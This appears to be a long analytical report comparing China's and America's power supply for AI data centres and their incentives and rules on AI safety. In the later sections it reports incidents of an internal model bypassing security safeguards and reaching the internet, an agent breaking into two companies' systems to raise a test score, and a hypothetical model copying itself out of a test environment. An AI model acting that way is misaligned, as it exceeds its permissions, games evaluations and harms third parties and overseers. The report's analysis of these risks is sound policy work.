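A data centre needs firm power, meaning electricity available at any hour, because its chips cost too much to leave idle overnight. It also needs very steady voltage. Wang Hongzhi, the head of China's National Energy Administration, said that even tiny deviations can corrupt data or damage equipment, according to 廖's *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时* (2026). AI makes it harder to keep the voltage steady because thousands of chips start and stop work together. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), finds that the load can swing by more than half of a site's rated capacity within a second. Operators use batteries to smooth the swings.

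The data centre also needs its own substation and transformers, and transmission lines that can bring enough power from the plants. Yew and Wen cite an IEA estimate that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies. Waits for critical grid parts have doubled in three years.

### Why a gigawatt of solar is not a gigawatt of supply

A power plant's capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW), is the most power it can produce at any moment. The energy it produces over time is measured in kilowatt-hours or, for whole countries, terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. China had 4,160 GW of capacity at the end of October 2026, including 1,330 GW of solar and 710 GW of wind, according to 新华网's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026).

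China's installed generating capacity was 10.9% higher at the end of October 2026 than a year earlier, but the average plant ran less. 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that in the first ten months of the year, plants generated as much electricity on average as they would in 2,406 hours at full power, 214 hours fewer than a year before. Those months contain 7,296 hours, so the average plant produced about a third of its maximum.

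Solar plants produce an even smaller share of their maximum output. China added 216 GW of solar in 2023, 278 GW in 2024 and 315 GW in 2025. A typical Chinese solar farm generates as much in a year as it would in about 1,200 hours at full power, so 1 GW of panels yields 1.2 TWh. A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh (1 GW × 8,760 hours). Generating that much would take about 7.3 GW of panels, and the data centre would still need another source of power at night. Batteries covering 14 hours of darkness would have to hold 14 GWh, and a cloudy week would require far more.

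On the same basis, the 315 GW added in 2025 supplies about 378 TWh a year, an average of 43 GW. That is more than twice what all of China's data centres used that year.

China's spare capacity also looks smaller without solar and wind. The energy analyst David Fishman told Fortune (2025) that China has always had at least 80% to 100% more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep a margin of about 15%. Excluding solar and wind, China had about 2,120 GW of capacity in October 2026. Its record demand in July 2025 was about 1,500 GW, so the margin was roughly 40%, and somewhat less if demand has since set new records. American grid operators discount solar and wind when they calculate their margins, so 40% is the fairer figure to compare with their 15%.

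Much of China's firm power comes from coal. Jeremy Wallace told the DigiChina forum that under the current five-year plan clean electricity will cover new demand but do little to replace coal. A data centre in Inner Mongolia may buy mostly wind and solar power over the year and still depend on coal on a calm night.

### The two countries compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, 2025 | 10,600 TWh | About 4,400 TWh |
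| Capacity added, 2025 | 445 GW (first 11 months) | 64 GW (official projection) |
| Expected growth in demand, 2026 | 5.5% | Almost 2% |
| Data centres' electricity use | 170 TWh, or 1.6% of the total (2025) | 192 TWh, or 4.7% (2024) |
| Forecast for data centres, 2030 | 800 TWh, or about 6% | 649 TWh, or 11.8% |
| Average price for heavy industry, 2024 | 7.7 cents per kilowatt-hour | 6.3 cents per kilowatt-hour |
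| Connecting a large data centre | Rarely a problem | Often takes years |

The capacity additions come from the South China Morning Post, the growth forecasts from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), and the prices from IEA figures in Dawn. The Chinese data-centre figures are official and appear in China Youth Daily's *算力用电年均新增一千亿度以上，怎么接住？* (2026). The American figures come from *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* calls grid connection "a non-issue in China", while some American utilities tell data centres to expect to wait years.

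Data centres in China and the United States use similar amounts of electricity, but the United States has about seven times as much AI compute. Much of the electricity runs ordinary websites and business software, and Chinese AI chips need more power for the same work. Even if China's data centres use more electricity than America's by 2030, China could still have much less AI compute.

The forecasts are also very uncertain. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects Chinese data centres to use 774 TWh in 2030, up from the 479 TWh it forecast a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *China's data centres will reportedly use more power than South Korea*. For the United States, Smith and colleagues give a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Their central forecast implies that data centres will add 457 TWh of demand between 2024 and 2030. Yet in *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand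 growth*, the IEA expects total American electricity demand to grow by only about 420 TWh in five years, half of it from data centres. Smith and colleagues start from planned equipment purchases and do not model shortages of grid power, which may explain part of the difference.

On average, heavy industry pays more for electricity in China than in the United States. In 2025, heavy industry in the European Union paid about twice the American price and just over 50% more than the Chinese price, according to the IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*, so the American price was about a quarter below China's. But prices vary within each country. A broker's note summarised in 中财网's *AI电力底座之争* (2026) puts the average commercial price in western China at about 0.39 yuan, or 5.8 cents, per kilowatt-hour. Particle.news' *Cheap Power From China's Expanding Grid Recasts the AI Race*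 cites a Wall Street Journal report that some Chinese data centres pay less than half of American rates. These data centres are probably in the west, subsidised, or both.

### How the Chinese state supplies the power

State-owned companies run China's grid, and the largest, State Grid, covers most of the country. They can build a line across several provinces without persuading private landowners and separate state regulators, as an American developer often must. China Youth Daily reports that China plans to invest more than 5 trillion yuan (about $750 billion) in its grid between 2026 and 2030, and had spent over 600 billion yuan of that by the end of September 2026.

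China's wind and sun are strongest in the west and north, far from the big eastern cities, so the grid companies use ultra-high-voltage lines to carry power between them. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power, which cuts the heat lost in the wire to a quarter because that loss rises with the square of the current. China had 43 of these lines by July 2026, according to *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Lines between regions could carry more than 380 GW.

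Planners also move data centres closer to sources of power, as part of the programme to shift computing west. People's Daily reports that computing's electricity use grew by an average of 66.5% a year over three years in the Inner Mongolia hub, twice the rate in the hub around Beijing. New data centres in the national computing hubs are supposed to get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources. Some of the green share comes from trading contracts, so it does not show what was generating the power at any given hour.

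A few data centres have their own lines to wind and solar farms. The first large project of this kind opened in July 2025 in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. It has 300 megawatts (MW) of wind and solar capacity and produces just over 800 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 91 MW. Its batteries can supply 45 MW, so a data centre using 91 MW would still need the public grid when the wind dropped at night. A similar project started in Zhongwei, in the northwest, in May 2026 with 500 MW of solar (Xie, 2026, *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*).

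The state is also trying to make data centres use power more flexibly. During a power shortage in northern Hebei one evening in August 2026, State Grid asked local data centres to cut back, and 11 of them freed more than 100 MW in less than ten minutes. Training runs can often pause for an hour, but each pause leaves expensive chips idle, so operators will expect compensation.

Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia pay up to half of the power bills of some large data centres that use Chinese chips. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that the subsidies came as technology companies faced higher electricity costs, because Beijing had stopped them from buying certain Nvidia chips that use less energy. The subsidies therefore offset part of what Beijing's chip policy costs these companies. Local taxpayers cover the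 discount, and the electricity costs as much to produce as before.

### How much of it was built for AI

Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, told China Daily (2026) that China's energy surge was meant to offset American chip controls. This is a fair description of the subsidies but a poor one of the buildout as a whole. Fishman traces China's surplus to decades of deliberate overbuilding that began long before the controls.

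Data centres also use too little electricity to explain the scale of the buildout. China's electricity demand grew by about 460 TWh in 2025, far more than the 170 TWh its data centres used in total that year. The IEA finds that industry accounted for half of the growth in demand over the past five years, while air conditioning and electric cars also added a lot. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* likewise describes other sources of demand as far more important for now.

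Energy security is another motive. Power shortages in 2021 closed factories and caused blackouts, and Wallace thinks the memory of them helps explain why planners are still cautious about giving up coal. China also imports most of its oil, so each electric car charged with domestic coal, wind or solar power reduces its dependence on foreign suppliers.

AI will matter more to China's electricity demand in the next few years. The official forecast implies that computing will add about 126 TWh a year until 2030. Officials expect total demand to grow by around 600 TWh a year, according to a headline linked from 每日经济新闻's *“十五五”全国算力用电量预计年均新增1000亿千瓦时以上* (2026), so computing would make up roughly a fifth of the increase.

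China is building some data centres because it has spare electricity. Fishman says China treats them as a convenient way to "soak up oversupply". Wind and solar made up 80% of the capacity China added in 2025, and the grid struggles to absorb it all, according to Huanqiu's *算力用电创新高* (2026). In May 2026 the government allowed wind and solar farms to supply groups of customers directly, and gave priority to computing. A western province with unsold electricity can benefit from selling it to a data centre, even one with mediocre chips.

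### Queues, gas turbines and power bills in the United States

American electricity demand barely grew for about 15 years, so utilities had little reason to build capacity in advance. Data centres then caused around half of the growth in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Li cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that grid operators will be able to serve only about 28% of the more than 1,000 GW of connections data-centre developers have requested.

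The requests overstate the shortage because developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project, and many projects will never go ahead. Smith and colleagues' central forecast for 2030 equals an average load of 74 GW (649 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours). Serving 28% of the requests would mean connecting about 280 GW, nearly four times as much. The shortage is mostly one of time and place. For example, a company might want 1 GW at a particular site next year, but the local utility cannot deliver it until 2031.

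Some companies are therefore building their own gas plants. Li reports that Amazon is developing a site in Texas with a planned 7.65 GW gas plant and no grid connection. The IEA expects on-site gas to power about 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but only about a fifth of the planned American projects have begun clearing land or building. A site without a grid connection needs spare turbines for breakdowns and sudden swings in load, so it needs 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses. Turbines are also scarce, after orders rose by 70% in 2025.

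Technology companies have also signed contracts for nuclear power, which is available at all hours and emits little carbon. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner closed in 2019 and will restart. If the 835 MW reactor runs 90% of the time, it will produce about 6.6 TWh a year, or 1% of what American data centres may need in 2030. Restarting a closed reactor is quicker than building a new one, but few closed reactors are in good enough condition. Most new reactors will start operating in the 2030s.

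Public opposition may be harder to overcome. According to Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?*, American electricity prices rose by 6.3% in the year to January 2026, and more than half of Americans surveyed blamed data centres for higher power costs. Data centres do sometimes raise bills. If a utility spends $1 billion on lines for a data centre and recovers the money from a million households, each household pays $1,000 over the life of the lines. But if the data centre pays for the lines, and its demand lets the utility use existing plants more fully, everyone's bills can fall. The IEA expects higher prices mainly where supply is already tight, which helps explain why a data centre can be unpopular in Virginia but welcome in Inner Mongolia.

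President Trump has said that technology companies "must pay their own way". In the November 2026 midterms, candidates of both parties campaigned on power bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, and voters backed limits on construction. Li cites research finding that local resistance blocked or delayed projects worth tens of billions of dollars in 2025. Chinese residents have far fewer ways to stop a project, and the government sets their electricity prices.

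### What cheap power is worth

Xie argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so companies will compete on price, and that electricity will determine who can charge the least. A rough cost breakdown suggests that electricity matters much less than Xie claims.

Suppose an American data centre that uses 1 GW costs $40 billion to build. Chips and other computing equipment, which last five years, account for $28 billion of that. Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, which last 20 years, account for the other $12 billion. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site implies about the same total cost per gigawatt, if each H100 equivalent needs 2 kilowatts including cooling.

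Now suppose a data centre in western China does the same amount of computing with Huawei's equipment. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses about 2.5 times as much energy per unit of compute as Nvidia's GB200 system, according to Aigazine. The Chinese site therefore needs 2.5 GW. To isolate the effect of power, the example assumes that computing equipment costs the same per unit of compute in both countries and buildings cost the same per gigawatt.

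| Yearly cost, in billions of dollars | United States, 6.3 cents | Western China, 5.8 cents | Western China, power bill halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | 5.60 | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Electricity | 0.55 | 1.27 | 0.64 |
| Total | 6.75 | 8.37 | 7.74 |

The Chinese site's chips need more power, so it uses 2.5 times as much electricity as the American one, but the subsidy keeps its electricity bill only slightly higher. The site still costs more overall because it needs more cooling and electrical equipment, though cheaper Chinese construction would narrow that gap. Chinese chips compare better with Nvidia's older H20, which the company designed for China. Wccftech cites a Financial Times figure that they are 30% to 50% less power-efficient than the H20, which means they use 1.4 to 2 times as much energy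 for the same work.

Electricity makes up only about 8% of the total cost in the United States. Halving its price would lower that total by 4%, too little to decide a price war in which labs routinely cut prices by much more. Better software can also save far more. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, although agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

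Getting power quickly is worth more to an American company than getting it cheaply. If its chips wait a year for a grid connection, they lose $5.6 billion of their value, as much as ten years of electricity would cost. Paying double for power from an on-site gas plant adds only $0.55 billion a year. Companies therefore accept the expense of spare turbines, and quick connections are probably a bigger advantage for China than low prices.

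### Power without chips

Cheap power cannot replace chips a company is unable to buy. If the Chinese site in the example could get only a fifth of its chips, free electricity would save it about $0.25 billion a year but would still leave it with only a fifth of the compute.

China will run out of advanced chips long before it runs out of electricity to power them. At 2 kilowatts each, its roughly two million H100 equivalents would draw 4 GW and use 35 TWh a year, or 0.3% of the country's electricity. Particle.news reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that China will have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030. That could run 200 million H100s, nearly nine times the computing power that Nvidia may produce in 2026.

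American power shortages could still help China by slowing its rival. If the construction pauses that UBS warned of left the United States with 30% less data-centre capacity in 2028 than expected, and its lead in compute would otherwise have stayed at seven to one, the lead would shrink to about five to one. American companies could recover part of the loss by building abroad.

China's advantage would grow quickly if it could get more chips, from its own factories or from abroad. Three million Nvidia H200s, the number the Council on Foreign Relations warned about, would need at most about 6 GW. China's grid could supply that easily, while an American developer might wait years for a connection of that size.

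## What each system rewards when speed and safety conflict

A lab with enough chips and electricity still has to decide how fast to build more capable models. Safety work takes staff, computing time and weeks that a rival may spend getting ahead. The hardest risk to plan for is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. American and Chinese labs both face this risk, but different people punish them for different mistakes.

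### Why a lab rarely slows down alone

An American lab that slows down may lose customers to a better model, and then investors and researchers too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a well-known problem in game theory, in which each side gains by pressing ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. With invented scores for one lab, it looks like this:

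| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows | 8 | 2 |
| Lab races | 10 | 5 |

If its rival slows down, a lab scores 10 points by racing and 8 by slowing down. If its rival races, it scores 5 by racing and 2 by slowing down. Both labs therefore race and score 5, although each would score 8 if both slowed down. A penalty of more than 3 points for racing would make slowing down the better choice in both cases.

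California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but the penalty is small so far. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum at $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Lawsuits can cost more, and they do lead companies to change their products. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and within weeks the company introduced parental controls. But people can sue only after someone has been harmed, so lawsuits do little about a disaster that has not happened yet.

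Staff can press for caution earlier, when they are hired. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, after which those companies usually take more interest in it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works best for the leading lab and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had warned that commercial incentives can also cause a race to the bottom.

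### What Chinese regulators punish

Chinese labs compete at least as hard as American ones, but the penalty they fear most is for breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, which could end their business now. They usually worry less about dangerous future capabilities. Lee (2026) argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Americans mostly debate safety against speed, while Chinese officials weigh control against speed.

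To register a chatbot for public use in China, a company must test it against a technical standard whose 2024 version lists 31 risks, including undermining state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and checks the answers to 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The list does not include loss of control, so a model could pass every test and still be dangerous as an agent with access to a company's computers.

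Officials have mixed incentives. Lee places the internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security on the side of control, and the state planners and the industry ministry on the side of speed, though their work overlaps. Local officials get credit for building data centres and spreading AI, but they also get blamed for unrest. That gives them reason to act on a fake video that could set off protests, and less reason to act on a failure that might happen in ten years, under a different mayor.

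In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. It began with political security, and one example was a convincing fake of a senior leader. Chen called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data, better monitoring and more Chinese technology, but did not propose slowing development.

### Which rules are binding

| Chinese document | What it covers | Force |
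|---|---|---|
| 15th Five-Year Plan (March 2026) | Registration, security assessments, monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Directs officials; sets no safety test for labs |
| AI Plus guidance (August 2025) | Opaque models, false answers, bias, emergency response | Guidance to provinces and ministries |
| Rules on generative AI and labelling (2023 and 2025) | Illegal content, personal data, unlabelled AI material | Binding on companies |
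| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Agents, open-source models, loss of control | Policy document with no penalties of its own |

The five-year plan has more on AI safety than the previous one, but aisafetychina found that the only specific harms it lists are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. In the AI Plus guidance, the State Council asks for an "inclusive and prudent" approach, with stricter treatment for riskier uses. Neither document includes a rule for when a lab must stop training a model.

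Chinese rules are strongest on content, social order and fraud, where regulators can see the harm and identify the company responsible. Mills reports that the internet regulator has sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules. According to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, the authorities began building a benchmark in July 2026 that also deals with familiar problems, such as data leaks and false answers.

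China addresses loss of control over AI mainly in documents that carry no penalties. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) describes the risk as an addition to the September framework, but ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) traces it to the 2024 version. So officials have taken the idea seriously for at least two years without requiring labs to pass a test for it.

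That may change. Thorbecke reports that officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. Courts are also beginning to set standards. Under an opinion from China's top court, a provider of AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. The opinion requires more care from developers as their systems become more autonomous, and its standard is stricter for robots (Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*).

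### What the labs test and publish

Until recently Chinese labs published very little about safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently all Chinese, between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 3.6% of them, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Several leading companies have since done more:

| Company | Model | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Hy4 | 81-page system card, including outside tests for frontier risks |
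| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Outside assessment of whether it could escape human control |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| Zhipu | GLM 5.3 | Security reviews, then release of the weights in stages |
| Alibaba | Latest flagship | New guardrails; more powerful version kept closed |

Thorbecke calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to include independent tests of frontier risks in a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and tests. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data. That is a stronger safeguard for an open model than training it to refuse, because users with the weights can often train the refusals away.

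The other measures are harder to judge. Alibaba may have kept its best model closed to make money from it. Lee notes that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks in the past without publishing the results.

Chinese research on these risks is growing too. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the consultancy Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Thorbecke also writes that a Shanghai lab linked to Fudan University tested five prominent open-weight models and detected early signs of the abilities a system would need to escape control.

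American labs disclose more, though not always on time. OpenAI has published system cards for its major models since GPT-4 in 2023, but xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one and published it weeks later. Because a lab chooses most of what goes into its own card, access for outsiders matters too.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. Nolan (2026) reported the promise in September, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, and in October six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR received access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. That same month, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. METR agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and it called the company's report "far from adequate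 for confidently ruling out misalignment". No Chinese lab appears to have given outsiders similar access.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. It was due to start in November and will now start in January at the earliest. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. No incident prompted the decision. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who moved earlier.

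Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It is also nearly half of the 93 days by which Moonshot's best open model trailed the frontier in early December. But Anthropic will lose less than six weeks of progress, because its other research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) models the delay and estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic keeps to it as AI takes over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research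 by about two weeks, and the proposed legal version would delay it by about two months.

So a company can restrain itself without an accident or an order, at least for a while. Anthropic was unusually well placed to do so. It had one of the best models and had gone public only 11 days earlier, after a record share sale (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its founders also hold enough votes to ignore unhappy shareholders. In this case shareholders were not unhappy, and the shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited in Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026).

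OpenAI is losing far more money, which makes it in some ways a harder test of whether a company will put safety before speed. It delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It had also paused training in the summer, after an AI agent trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs.

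Critics doubt that such decisions will last. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale, and that outside monitors, unlike bank regulators, are not backed by legal penalties. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions. The November delay answers part of Karpf's complaint because Anthropic did eventually give something up, but Adler's concern remains because the company can change its mind at any time.

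### When Chinese officials have held AI back

There is no public record of Chinese officials ordering a lab to stop training a model because it might escape control. The nearest case is the delayed release of Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot. Baidu showed it to invited testers in March 2023 but did not open it to the public until 31 August, after new rules had taken effect and regulators had cleared it. That wait of more than five months was much longer than Anthropic's delay, and Baidu had little choice about it. But regulators were concerned about what the chatbot might say, and Baidu could keep improving the model while it waited.

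Officials have also slowed robotaxis in Wuhan and asked for caution where AI threatens many jobs, in both cases to prevent unrest. The Chinese state has thus shown that it can hold AI back, but not yet that it would do so for the reason Anthropic gave.

### The case for a state that can order a halt

A government that can stop every lab at once does not have to wait for the labs to trust one another. If three American labs each had an 80% chance of keeping to a voluntary pause, and decided independently, the chance that all three would do so would be about 51% (0.8³). In China, one decision might be enough. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot compete fiercely, but all four switched off photo recognition in their chatbots for the same few days during the June 2025 university entrance exams so that students could not use it to cheat.

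Thorbecke adds that Beijing has a selfish reason to use this power, since the Party has little to gain from AI systems that threaten its control.

Beijing's power to order a halt helps only if its leaders want one. In September the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as "fearmongering". President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", so American labs would not have had an order from Washington either. Central control also means that one bad judgement at the top applies to every lab, whereas a cautious American company can act on its own. And Beijing cannot recall an open-weight model that people around the world have already downloaded.

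Neither government can stop the other's labs. Lifland thinks a safe transition to superintelligence would require many years of slower progress, and that this would take a deal with China because the American lead is far shorter. According to Fudan University's summary of one proposal for a pause, a lab that stopped alone would fall behind without making AI much safer, so labs in several countries would have to stop together and prove that they had. Beijing's power over its companies would help it keep a promise to stop, but other governments would still need a way to check.

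### Who hears about a problem

A state can halt a dangerous project only if it learns of the danger. Suppose an engineer at a Chinese lab sees a model copy itself out of a test environment. The engineer can tell a manager, who can tell the regulator. But if the manager keeps quiet to protect a product launch, or a local official keeps quiet to protect a favoured company, the engineer has few other places to go, because newspapers, courts and campaign groups all need the Party's tolerance. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19.

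The Chinese state works hard to get such information for itself. Rules in force since November 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one to four hours. In 2021, an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program used worldwide. The company told the volunteers who maintained the program but was slow to tell the industry ministry, which suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. A company that remembers this penalty will report a flaw to the state first and may not tell anyone else.

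Beijing may well hear of an incident that a company would like to hide, which weakens the argument about silenced critics. But the argument is strengthened because foreign labs whose models have the same flaw probably would not hear of it, and neither would Chinese researchers who might think the official response inadequate.

Open weights partly make up for this. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers promote them partly because security teams can inspect and modify the models. A researcher in London can test Kimi without asking Moonshot, but can study Claude only as far as Anthropic allows. Open weights help only with models a lab has published. The incidents at OpenAI involved systems still inside the company, and outsiders know about them because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

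American companies can also silence people. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them, and SB 53 now protects employees who report catastrophic risks. American engineers still have more ways to raise safety concerns than Chinese engineers do, which is the best safety argument for the current American system.

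### Does a focus on deployment make stopping easier?

China's emphasis on spreading AI could reduce the pressure to race. A hospital wants a cheap model that rarely makes mistakes, and may not care whether an American lab has a more capable one. Ordinary use also reveals faults while they are small. If one clinic's AI agent orders the wrong drug, regulators can act before thousands of clinics install the same agent.

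But AI Plus has deadlines too, and Lee points out that Chinese industrial policy puts exceptional weight on rapid adoption. Officials who must show progress by 2027 may install agents before anyone has tested them properly. As more of the economy relies on these agents, switching them off becomes more disruptive.

Pausing the training of new models would do little harm at first to an economy focused on deployment, because existing models would keep working, but withdrawing a model already in use could close clinics and factories. China's approach therefore makes a training pause easier and a withdrawal harder. In the United States, a training pause is for now more expensive than a withdrawal, because investors have paid for data centres in the expectation of better models. Either country could make a withdrawal less disruptive by keeping people who can still do the work without AI, but a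 government counting on AI to replace missing workers will have fewer of them.

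## Where the two paths are likely to lead

The risk to either country of slowing down depends on how far apart their models are. In late 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models trail the best American models by about three to five months on broad tests, and by more on hacking and difficult scientific work. Whether the gap grows depends mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

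| Models compared | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models (December 2026) | Raschka's comparison | 93 days |
| Kimi K3 and American models (July 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 and American models (July 2026) | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Best open-weight and best closed models (early 2026) | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
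| Best Chinese and best American models (since 2023) | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models | British hacking tests | 4–7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models (April 2026) | American government tests | About 8 months |

The Kimi K3 estimates come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a newsletter analysis. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives the average for early 2026, and Epoch AI gives the figures since 2023. The hacking results come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The last row comes from CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre.

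Each gap is the time since American models first reached the level Chinese models have now. A Chinese lab may need much longer than that to reach the current American level.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests by estimating each model's ability, c, and each test's difficulty, d, and steepness, k. The expected score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(c − d)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%, so a good result on a hard test is stronger evidence of ability than the same result on an easy one. The testing company Artificial Analysis instead gives each test a fixed weight. In July, 58% of its index came from agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit Kimi K3. That helps explain why the model looked six weeks behind on one index and five months behind on the other.

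In October Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% of it uses questions or answers the public cannot see. Labs can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. On the new index, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model was 12 points instead of 3, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46, although Kimi came first on one of the nine tests. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that Moonshot had promised to publish K3.1 Pro's full weights by 4 November. The best models that people could already download scored 32. The new index also contains harder scientific and coding tasks, so leaked questions may explain only part of the wider gap.

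Gaps in percentages are even harder to interpret. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relays Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. None of these figures measures time. A model that scores 46 points is 21% behind one that scores 58. If testers added easy questions worth 40 points and both models answered them all correctly, the scores would be 86 and 98 and the gap only 12%, although neither model had changed.

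A model can also be close to the frontier in one skill and far behind in another. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's ability to attack computers (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi never managed to run its own code, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated company network, Kimi completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

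Comparing only released models misses some of the American lead. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview, but the public did not get the comparable Fable 5 until June. Counting from internal use would add about three and a half months to Anthropic's lead at that point, if the February version was as good as the later one. Chinese labs also keep some models to themselves, so the American lead over them may not grow by the full three and a half months.

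### Forecasts and their record

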